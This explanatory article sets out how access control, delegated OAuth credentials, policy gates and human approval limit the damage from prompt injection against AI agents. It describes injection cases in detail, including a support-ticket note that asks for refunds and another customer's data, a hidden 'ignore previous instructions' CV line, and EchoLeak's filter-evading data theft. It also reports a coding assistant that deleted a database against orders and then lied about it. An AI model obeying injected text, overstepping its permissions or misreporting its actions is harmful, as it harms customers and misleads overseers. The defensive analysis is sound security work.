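# Limiting Prompt Injection with Access Control and Human Approval

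## Prompt injection and why permissions matter

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It became a serious security problem once developers connected models to email, databases and payment systems, because an attacker could then use the model to move money or leak files. No known technique prevents it completely, so defenders also try to limit the damage. Much of that protection comes from two controls, identity and access management (IAM) and human approval. IAM restricts who can access the model and what the model can access. Human approval blocks an important action until a person consents to it.

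### Agents, tool calls and injected text

A language model takes a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself it can only return text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output causes actions in other systems. A developer gives the model a list of functions and the arguments each one takes. To use a function, the model writes a request known as a tool call, such as a request to send an email with the address and message filled in. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

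A company might use such an agent for customer support, where it reads incoming tickets and has tools to view customer records, send email, issue refunds and change who may use an account and what they may do there. An attacker submits a ticket that begins with an ordinary complaint about a late parcel and ends with a note to "the support assistant". In the note, the attacker claims that the billing team has already verified this customer, and tells the assistant to refund the last order in full and email another customer's record to an address provided in the ticket. The ticket enters the model's input alongside the company's real instructions, and if the model follows the note, the surrounding software will run the tool calls just as it would for a genuine request.

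An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the model reads it in a document, email, web page or tool result. The note in the ticket is an indirect injection because the agent fetches the ticket from the ticket system. If the company also offered the agent as a chat window, the attacker could type the same note there, and the injection would be direct. A login page can keep strangers out of the chat window, but it doesn't stop the agent from fetching malicious text while working for a logged-in employee.

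In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported direct injection to OpenAI, calling it "command injection". The term "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter the same month, and the developer Simon Willison popularized it in September. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in 2023 and successfully attacked several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

### No boundary between instructions and data

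The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A careless web application inserts whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL command. If the application puts the visitor's name between quotation marks, the visitor can type a closing quotation mark followed by their own SQL, and the database will run it.

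Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the command with a placeholder for the customer's name, and sends the name separately as a value. The database engine takes instructions only from the command, so it searches for a customer with exactly the name the visitor typed, including any quotation marks.

Language models have no counterpart to the placeholder. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line of text. The line tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the hidden line as one run of tokens and predicts the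 next token from all of it. A developer can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are just more tokens in the same run.

Developers can make a model harder to fool by running detectors over incoming text, training the model to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and marking untrusted passages. Microsoft found that marking these passages makes injection harder. David C recommends such measures but warns that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He sees little value in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

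In most places he writes that injection may never be fully mitigated, but in one he writes that the risk can't be mitigated. His reasoning supports only the weaker claim. The missing boundary means that nobody can offer the kind of guarantee a parameterised query gives. It doesn't determine how often attacks get through, which has to be measured and varies with the model and the attacker. Even the weaker claim is a serious problem for a designer, because a support desk takes in text from strangers all day and some of them can keep trying.

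### The confused deputy

David C says designers should stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do what they have no authority to do themselves.

The phrase comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the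 billing file and told the compiler to send its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The faulty line of code is surprisingly hard to identify. Hardy considered the obvious checks and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want to put it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. His remedy was the capability, a handle that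 identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file and use one supplied by the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

Like Hardy's compiler, the support agent holds authority that the people supplying its input don't have, in this case the company's authority over records, refunds and permissions. The agent is worse off than the compiler because its confusion is inherent. The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but a model has no separate code for handling the company's instructions and those in a ticket.

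The remaining defense is to limit the deputy's powers. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst result would be. He puts more weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that constrains what the system can do, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also recommends logging tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them. He passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would severely limit the support agent. While handling a stranger's ticket, it could do only what the stranger may do, so it couldn't change permissions and probably couldn't issue refunds. Many companies will want a more powerful agent and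 will have to decide how much risk they can accept. If the remaining risk is greater than that, David C says, the job may not suit a language model.

### Identity, permission and consent

Organisations already use identity and access management, a set of rules and software, to establish who or what is making a request and determine what it may do. Authentication proves identity, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines whether that identity may perform a particular action. For example, a support employee authenticates when she logs in, and authorization determines whether she may refund $2,000.

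Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. Developers often give agents more than that by accident. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, describes typical cases. In one, a tool that only needs to read from a database connects with an identity that can also update, insert and delete data. In another, a tool meant to read one user's documents uses a privileged account that can open everyone's.

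That document tool raises the question of whose identity a tool call should carry, which rarely comes up with human staff. If the support agent connects to the refund system as itself, the refund system receives a valid request from a trusted company program, with nothing to show that a stranger's ticket prompted it. Tymshare's operating system was in the same position as the refund system. One answer is a delegated credential, a limited and usually short-lived token that lets an agent act for a particular user, within that user's rights.

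A policy gate is ordinary software outside the model that allows, refuses or holds each tool call. OWASP says the systems that receive the agent's requests should check every one against policy, rather than rely on the model to decide what it may do. Writing "never refund more than $100" into the model's standing instructions only advises the model, so a company that wants an access control needs to have the refund system reject anything above $100.

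Some actions are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. These are mostly critical actions, which are costly, hard to reverse, or change who has access to what. The gate can hold such an action for human approval, so that it runs only if a person consents.

### Expected harm

A simple product shows where each control acts:

expected harm = *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that an injection succeeds and *D* is the damage that the agent's permissions allow. As a hypothetical example, if one in a hundred malicious tickets succeeds and the support agent can refund up to $5,000 without approval, the expected harm from refunds is 0.01 × $5,000, or $50 per malicious ticket. Halving *p* through better training would reduce this to $25, while capping refunds at $100 would reduce it to $1 with the same model.

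Tickets are also easy to send. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.01, a hundred tickets give the attacker about a 63% chance. If *p* is halved, the attacker needs about two hundred tickets for the same chance, which is only a minor obstacle. The cap limits the loss from each ticket, but the attacker still collects up to $100 each time one works. OWASP recommends rate limits because they slow the losses and give people time to notice.

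An action held for human approval does harm only if the injection fools the model and the reviewer then allows the action. If *c* is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer blocks, expected harm becomes *p* × (1 − *c*) × *D*. A reviewer who catches nine in ten dangerous actions cuts expected harm to a tenth, while one who approves everything does not reduce it. Attackers can also influence the reviewer. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes cases in which an agent's confident, polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions.

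| Control | What it changes | On the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model, marking untrusted text | Lowers *p* | The model ignores more of the notes in tickets |
| Authenticating whoever submits text | Cuts the number of attempts | Only customers with accounts can file tickets |
| Least privilege | Lowers *D* | The agent has no tool for changing permissions |
| Delegated credential | Lowers *D* | The agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote in |
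| Policy gate | Lowers *D* | The refund system rejects refunds above $100 |
| Human approval | Multiplies harm by 1 − *c* | An employee must confirm a change of permissions |

*D* is hard to work out from a list of permissions, because permissions can do more harm together than separately. Viewing records does little harm if the agent can't send anything out, and sending email does little harm if the agent knows no secrets, but an agent that can do both can leak the customer database. OWASP describes a personal assistant that only needs to summarise a mailbox but has a mail tool that can also send. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Any of three changes would prevent the leak: a mail tool that can only read, a login with read-only scope, or a rule that the user reviews each draft and presses "send". The ability to change account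 permissions is even more dangerous, because an attacker can use the agent to gain access that works without it, and *D* then includes whatever the attacker can do with that access.

The two factors also aren't independent, since attackers will work harder on an agent that can move more money. *D* stays the same even when there is no attacker. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes an example that OWASP took from the software company Replit, where a coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 after explicit instructions to change nothing. The assistant also fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could undo the deletion. An attacker could have used the same permissions to do this deliberately.

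### Permissions and approval in OWASP's lists

OWASP's ranking of risks for language-model applications shows how the standard advice has developed. The first edition came out in August 2023 and the 2025 edition in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). From the start, the advice on prompt injection, the top entry, included limiting the model's access with role-based permissions and requiring the user's consent for privileged actions (OWASP, 2023).

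OWASP kept prompt injection first on its 2025 list and put "Excessive Agency" sixth. It attributes excessive agency to tools that can do more than the task requires, overly broad permissions, and too much autonomy. Least privilege addresses the first two. To limit autonomy, OWASP calls for a person to approve high-impact actions before they run. It suggests building the approval into the tool itself, so that a function that posts to social media, for example, requires the user's approval first.

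OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list of security risks for LLM applications in August, drawing on expert opinion and thousands of recorded incidents. Prompt injection is still first, and Excessive Agency has climbed to third. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's announcement that security must now be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition also warns developers against using a model's hidden instructions as the only control on authorization.

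Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, the top entry on OWASP's list, would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims never worked out what had happened. The case for Excessive Agency is stronger. Michael Bargury, who has a commercial interest because his company Zenity sells security for agents, calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

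## Controlling who can send text to the model

The natural place to start with access control is the interface where the model receives requests. Suppose the support company gives its employees a chat window where they can ask the agent about customers and tell it to issue refunds. The company can put each request through a series of checks before it reaches the model, with each check stopping a different kind of attacker.

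### From the sender to the model

The company can first restrict the server to connections from its own network or its VPN, a private encrypted connection for remote staff. A stranger on the internet then can't even reach the login page, and neither can a thief who has an employee's password but no access to the network. The restriction doesn't protect against malware on an employee's laptop, and the company can't use it for a public chat window.

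Next the employee logs in. This stops outsiders who can reach the server, and it identifies the employee for every later step. But the login shows only that the sender has the right password or key, so anyone who steals one can log in as its owner. A second factor, such as a code from a phone, makes this harder. Programs that call a model usually send only an API key, which is a long secret string.

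The role check stops insiders from using an agent that their job doesn't entitle them to use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that. If only the IT group could prompt the agent, the insider could not have sent the request. The agencies also recommend checking permissions at each request, since an attacker can exploit an "allow" that the system stored at start-up and never rechecked.

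A rate limit caps how many requests one account can make in an hour. It stops a sender from overloading the server or running up the bill, which *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) classifies as resource exhaustion. It also slows anyone who keeps rewording an injection until it works, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

If the company runs the agent for several client firms, it has to keep each firm's conversations, stored memory and document indexes separate. The software should choose which set to use based on the login, never on anything the sender types. Otherwise a client with a valid account could ask for a rival's records, or plant text that the agent will read while it works for the rival.

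The server also records who sent what and when. The company can use this log to find and close the account behind an attack, though logging alone doesn't stop anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against giving agents write access to logs, because a hijacked agent could erase the evidence.

### Model servers open to the internet

Many operators have none of these checks. The best measurements are of Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. After installation, it accepts connections only from the same machine, and its local interface requires no login. That is reasonable until someone changes one setting and opens it to the internet. Operators can also expose it by accident. Ollama's example for Docker, a tool for packaging software, makes the port reachable from other machines, and Docker routes traffic around a common Linux firewall,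 so an operator may think the port is closed when it isn't.

The security company Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers on November 10, 2026 and found 7,675 running Ollama. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, showed signs of access by strangers. Anyone who reaches an open server can download or create models on it, which then appear in its model list. Rapid7 found marker entries with names like "zzvitals-beacon" on 3,091 servers. On 55 servers, it found encoded paths to files such as the system's password file, which shows what the intruders were looking for but not that they obtained it. The share of servers with intruders could be higher, because an intruder can delete entries from the list.

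Other counts are much larger, mostly because they measure something else. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study conducted with the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days. That total includes every address seen, and 36% of the addresses appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts produced roughly three quarters of the sightings. A reachable host may also fail to answer. In Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), about 1,500 of about 10,600 public Ollama hosts answered at least one of the two short questions researchers sent them.

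Counts that go beyond Ollama are harder to interpret. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% weren't necessarily usable without a login, because an application can have its own login page behind an open address. Censys counted 267,915 addresses exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months, but *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that this total covers 44 products. The most common is n8n, a workflow automation tool, with 113,926 hosts. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) repeats Censys's caution that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

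Strangers find these servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes decoys that looked like badly configured model servers. The first malicious request came within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests to generate anything. Most of the traffic was attempts to find out what the servers offered, such as requests for the list of models. Sysdig, a security company, has caught a more serious case, in which an attacker found an open Ollama server and used it, without a quota or a bill, as the model behind an attack tool.

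An intruder who gets into a server that runs only a model gets free computing. If the server is connected to company documents, the intruder can also read those without an injection. SentinelOne gives the example of simply asking which API keys appear in the code. Rapid7 found embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching, on 28% of the open servers and suspects that many of them serve internal documents. SentinelOne also reports that 48% of hosts advertise tool calling, and it treats tools without authentication as the most severe risk. The 48% figure is weak evidence of connected tools, though, because a host can advertise tool calling when an installed model supports it, even if no tool is attached.

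*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, a 2026 measurement study, found one exposed Ollama server even among home routers and similar devices. It gives the standard advice, which is to keep the model server reachable only from its own machine and put any remote access behind a VPN or a proxy that requires a login. The operator has to check that the proxy does require one, because the example in Ollama's own documentation only forwards requests.

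### Stolen keys

A login does not stop someone who has a valid key. Lenhard has also written about a market that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. Attackers can steal keys from a gateway, a program that passes requests to several model providers and stores a key for each. Censys (2026) reports that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway without needing to log in, and that a single break-in exposes the keys for every provider the gateway connects to. The number of LiteLLM gateways on the open internet nearly doubled in nine months.

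The harm a thief can do with a stolen key depends on what it gives access to. A model provider's key lets the thief use the model at the company's expense, but not reach the refund tool or customer records, which are in the company's own software. An employee's login to the support agent is far more valuable because the thief can use it to give instructions to an agent with all its tools attached. The company can limit both kinds of theft by replacing keys often and giving each program its own key.

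### Prompting the model and writing what it reads

All of this concerns people who prompt the model. For most agents, a far larger group of people write what the model later reads, including anyone who can file a ticket, edit a shared document, email an employee or publish a web page that the agent might open.

Requiring a login stops outsiders from injecting prompts directly, but it doesn't prevent indirect injection. For example, an employee with the right role might log in from the office and ask the support agent to summarize the morning's tickets. Her request passes every check, but one of the tickets the agent fetches contains the note that asks for a refund and another customer's record. The stranger who wrote the note never connected to the model's server, and the interface log records an ordinary question from an authorized employee.

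Memory makes this worse because some agents save notes for later sessions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* warns that an agent can keep acting on a corrupted note long after the original source is gone. Someone whose text reached the agent once may therefore influence what it does for other people weeks later.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 researchers at Aim Security demonstrated a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product that thousands of companies used. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats for related passages and adding them to the model's input. Only employees could open Copilot, but it also searched incoming mail, which anyone could send. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an attacker could exploit the flaw with a single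 email from any address.

When the employee later asked Copilot a question about her work, its search could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential files. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the model's input and put it in the web address of an image. Her browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without her clicking on anything. The attack put everything in Copilot's input at risk, including the chat history and whatever it had retrieved from her mailbox, stored files and Teams conversations.

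*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several Microsoft defences. A classifier that looked for injections missed the email because it read like instructions to a human colleague. A filter that removed outside links missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of them belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request. None of these defences depended on who had sent the email. Ravia thinks that was the underlying mistake, and compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach files, which is the same problem Hardy's compiler had.

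Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. EchoLeak does prove that data could be stolen this way, but "weaponized" is a little strong, because nobody has reported an attack on a customer and, as far as anyone knows, only researchers ever used it.

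It isn't clear whether a careful administrator could have closed the EchoLeak vulnerability. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim Security's knowledge, no configuration would have helped. But the question-and-answer page for Aim's *EchoLeak* says organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added such options, so the setting may have arrived with the fix.

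The same kind of flaw has turned up since. ShadowLeak used hidden instructions in an email to attack ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. It was reported to OpenAI in June 2025 and fixed in early August. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have noticed the theft. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists another injection flaw in Copilot from March 2026, which scored 7.1 and required some user action.

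### Restricting what the model reads

A company can also limit whose text the model reads, whether the text comes from email or another source. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that an email agent process only messages from trusted senders, but acknowledges that such limits make the agent less useful.

| What the model reads | Restriction | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Approved senders only | Help with messages from new customers, suppliers and job applicants |
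| Shared documents | An employee reviews each one before it enters the index | Up-to-date answers, since the agent can't find a document until someone has read it |
| Web pages | Approved sites only | Open-ended research |
| Memory | Nothing kept between sessions, or only facts that a user confirms | An agent that remembers earlier work |

A sender check must not rely on the name on a message alone, because anyone can forge it. Mail servers can verify that a message came from the domain it claims, but a verified message can still contain an attacker's text. An attacker may have taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox, or a colleague may have forwarded a stranger's email. Approved websites have a similar weakness if they let visitors post comments.

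Review before indexing works best for material that changes slowly, such as manuals and policies. The reviewer should see the plain text that the model will receive, because a document can hide text by making it white on a white background. Approval should apply only to the version reviewed, or an attacker can submit something harmless and edit it afterwards. Even then, a reviewer may approve an instruction that looks like ordinary office advice, which is how the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier.

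A less drastic option is to let outside material in but keep it away from anything confidential. Reddy and Gujral propose never placing email from outside inline with internal documents. The software that assembles the input would have to enforce this using a record of where each passage came from. An employee could still have Copilot summarise a supplier's email, but she couldn't ask whether the supplier's new delivery dates clash with the internal project plan. Questions like that are a large part of why companies buy such an assistant.

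### A support desk that takes tickets from strangers

The support agent can't use a list of approved senders, because its job is to read messages from people the company doesn't know. Accepting tickets only from customers with accounts would reduce the number of attackers and tie each ticket to an account the company can close. But it would also shut out people who can't log in, who are among those who most need support, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from opening an account.

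Accounts do make a rate limit possible. If one malicious ticket in a hundred succeeds, as before, and each account may file five a day, an attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of success per day. Twenty accounts raise the chance back to 63%. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company checks new accounts, and the resale market that Lenhard describes shows that people register accounts in bulk when it is profitable.

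The company could also replace the free-text box with a form that has a field for the order number and a menu of common problems. Software can fully check both, so a ticket containing only these can't carry an injection. Customers could report many late parcels this way. Those with unusual problems would still need a free-text option, and an attacker would choose it too.

The company can easily stop one ticket from affecting the next. It can start the agent with no memory of earlier tickets each time, and keep raw tickets out of the shared index. If a ticket contains a useful solution, an employee can write it up as a help article. The agent will learn about new problems more slowly, but it won't retrieve a stranger's note from the index while working for someone else.

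The note still reaches the model when the agent handles the ticket that contains it. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a proposal that no high-risk agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A support desk has to accept untrusted content, so to follow the proposal, the company would have to remove either the agent's access to private customer records or its ability to send anything outside the company.

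## Giving an agent its own identity and limited credentials

Most companies will want the support agent to keep both its access to customer records and its ability to send email. They can still limit which records it can open and what it can do with them. Those limits depend on the credentials the agent's software presents when it calls another system.

### Three ways to connect an agent

The company can let the agent use an employee's login. It can have the agent act on everyone's behalf through a service account, which is an account for a program. Or it can give the agent its own identity and issue a delegated credential for each job.

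| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can do | What the audit log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's full login | Anything the employee can do, in every system she uses | The employee did it |
| Shared service account | Anything that any user of the agent might need, for any customer | The service account did it, for nobody in particular |
| Own identity with a delegated credential | Only what the credential allows, until it expires | The agent did it for a named employee |

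Letting an agent use an employee's login takes almost no setup. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern, along with running agents on an employee's computer under her account. Other systems then can't tell the agent from the employee. If the agent issues a refund, she can't prove that she didn't do it, and an employee who abuses her access can blame the agent. To cut the agent off, the company has to change her password.

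A service account avoids these problems but tends to accumulate permissions. The support agent works for junior staff and supervisors, so its account needs a supervisor's permissions. A junior employee can then get a supervisor-sized refund by asking for it, without any prompt injection. Afterwards, an investigator can't tell who requested the refund. Enterprise Security Tech notes that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while looking legitimate in the logs. Many agents also use API keys that last for months or years, which NIST says people often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs.

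An agent with its own identity has its own entry in the company's directory and its own key, so the company can shut it off without affecting anyone else. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) calls it delegation when such an agent uses some of a person's rights under its own name. In impersonation, the receiving system can't distinguish the agent from the person. An impersonation credential can also be narrow and short-lived, so it can limit damage just as well, but it leaves no record of whether the agent or the person acted.

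Identifying the agent also lets the other system treat it differently from a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had the physician's abilities and gives it a patient's full records, including a video that the text-only agent can't process. The agent's diagnosis includes a stock caveat, which the physician overlooks. With information about the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

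### Delegation step by step

Delegation usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets one program use part of a person's account on another service without learning the password. A traveler might let a calendar service read her itinerary from an airline this way. An authorization server issues credentials called tokens, which are typically short pieces of signed text. The signature lets the system that receives a token detect any alteration.

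The agent's software first sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, where she logs in, sees that the agent wants to read customer records and issue refunds, and agrees. The server then issues an access token that names her and lists the permissions, or scopes, she agreed to.

The software could present this token to every system, but then each system would receive the same broad credential. Token exchange avoids that. Before calling the record system, the software sends the authorization server the employee's token and a second token that identifies the agent, and asks for a new one for the record system alone. The server checks the request against company policy. The employee's token may include a field called "may_act", which names who is allowed to act for her. If the request passes, the server issues something like this simplified token:

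```json
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "sub": "employee-118",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "records.company.example",
  "scope": "record:read",
  "customer": "C-2207",
  "ticket": "T-4812",
  "exp": "10:05"
}
```

The field "iss" names the server that issued the token. The support agent ("act") is acting for employee 118 ("sub"). The token works only at the record system ("aud"), only for reading, and only until 10:05. The company added the customer and ticket fields itself, because the scope "record:read" alone would let the agent read every customer's record. NIST says concern over such coarse scopes led to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows permissions to be specified in finer detail.

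If the agent now reads the malicious note and tries to fetch another customer's record, the record system rejects the request because the token covers only customer C-2207.

This protection fails if the model can choose what goes into the token. Ordinary software should fill in the customer number from the account that filed the ticket, before the model reads the text. Otherwise, a hijacked model could request a token for whichever customer the attacker named. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that scope selection may depend on a model. The software should also keep the token out of the model's input, since an injection could make the model reveal it.

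The security of the exchange depends largely on how the company configures it. If the software sends only the employee's token, the new token can't record that she delegated authority to the agent, so the agent impersonates her. If the authorization server doesn't require the software to authenticate, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others. The standard allows the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, so the company has to set that policy. Some newer designs use cryptography to stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has.

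Agents sometimes hand work to other agents. An exchanged token can record the whole chain by nesting one "act" field inside another, but under the standard, receiving systems must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields when deciding on access. For example, a research agent might read a malicious web page and pass a request to the support agent. The token sent to the record system would name both agents, but the system couldn't refuse the request because of the research agent's involvement. The authorization server therefore has to reduce the permissions when it exchanges the token.

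Each token should also work at only one service. A request that lists several services and several scopes covers every scope at every service. For example, the agent needs only to read customer records and create refunds. If the software requests "read" and "create" for both the record system and the refund system in one request, it also asks for permission to create customer records and read refunds.

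Expiry limits how long a token is useful. In an example from Jones and colleagues' standard, a token for a back-end service lasts one minute. A short lifetime helps most against theft, because many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs both. Neither measure does much against injection, because a hijacked agent can act within seconds, and its own software holds the key and replaces expired tokens.

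The company may need to cancel permission early, such as when it discovers an attack or an employee leaves. Revoking the employee's original token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that the software obtained with it, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. A system that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting an exchanged token until it expires. An attacker might therefore keep access for up to five minutes with a five-minute token, or up to a day with a day-long one. Long jobs also need a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the software uses to get new access tokens after the employee has gone home, and the company must revoke that too.

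Revocation is harder when several people share an agent. VERA, a design that the survey covers, keeps a graph of who has delegated to whom. The company can cut one person's link to the agent, and the agent keeps its access as long as someone else's authorization independently supports it.

South and colleagues propose a more explicit form of delegation. One token identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and includes details such as its known limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both. A service can check that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents, and whether that person granted the permission. This would help most when the agent deals with outside organizations, which can't look it up in the company's directory.

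### The intersection rule

An agent should have a permission only if the user has it, the agent has it and the task needs it:

effective permissions = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*U* is the set of things the user may do, *A* is what the agent may do, *T* is what the task needs, and ∩ means keeping only what the sets have in common. OAuth tokens can carry the information needed to apply this rule, but the company has to make its authorization server and services enforce the rule.

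For example, an employee asks the support agent to handle a ticket about a late $60 order. She can issue refunds of up to $2,000, but the company has capped the agent's refunds at $100. The agent also works for the fraud team, so it can read that team's notes, which she can't read.

| Permission | Employee | Agent | This ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record of the customer who wrote in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
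| Read other customers' records | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund up to $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund more than $100 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read the fraud team's notes on the customer | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Change who may use an account | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The employee has five of these permissions, the agent has four and the ticket calls for three, but only two appear in all three sets. The employee's limits keep her from using the agent to read the fraud team's notes. The agent's limits keep an attacker from using it to issue large refunds or change permissions, even when it is working for someone who may do both. Only the task's limits stop the malicious note from making the agent retrieve another customer's record, because the employee and the agent may both open any record.

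*T* is also the hardest set to define. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources, such as files, databases and tools. Ordinary software can make a folder read-only, but it can't reliably limit an agent to a task such as "draft a financial report". South and colleagues recommend using resource limits as the foundation and translating task limits into them where possible.

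The paper suggests that a language model could translate a user's plain-language instructions into a formal policy. For example, a user might write that the agent can use the directories for one project but not the financial folders. The user then checks and corrects the model's draft before it takes effect. The paper leaves testing how reliably models do this to future work. The model should draft the policy before it sees any untrusted text, because an attacker could otherwise use that text to influence the policy.

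A support desk could instead set permissions by type of ticket. A late-parcel ticket might give access to one record and one small refund, while an account-recovery ticket might allow more. But if the model decides the type by reading the ticket, an attacker will write one that resembles the type with the widest permissions. The company has to assume that strangers can get the permissions of any ticket type they can choose.

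Some tickets arrive at night, when no employee is present to delegate anything. The company could let the agent act entirely on its own authority, but the rule would then no longer include *U*. Alternatively, it could treat the logged-in customer who filed the ticket as the user. Under the rule that David C passed on, the agent could then do only what that customer could do on the company's website.

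### Permission-aware retrieval

The intersection rule also applies to documents. To let an agent search a company's files, developers usually build an index with an account that can read all of them. If the search doesn't filter results by the user's permissions, an employee can learn what is in a confidential file by asking about it.

Permission-aware retrieval prevents this by storing each document's access list with its text in the index. The search returns only passages that both the employee and the agent may read. It has to remove the others before they enter the model's input, because the model might not follow an instruction to keep them secret.

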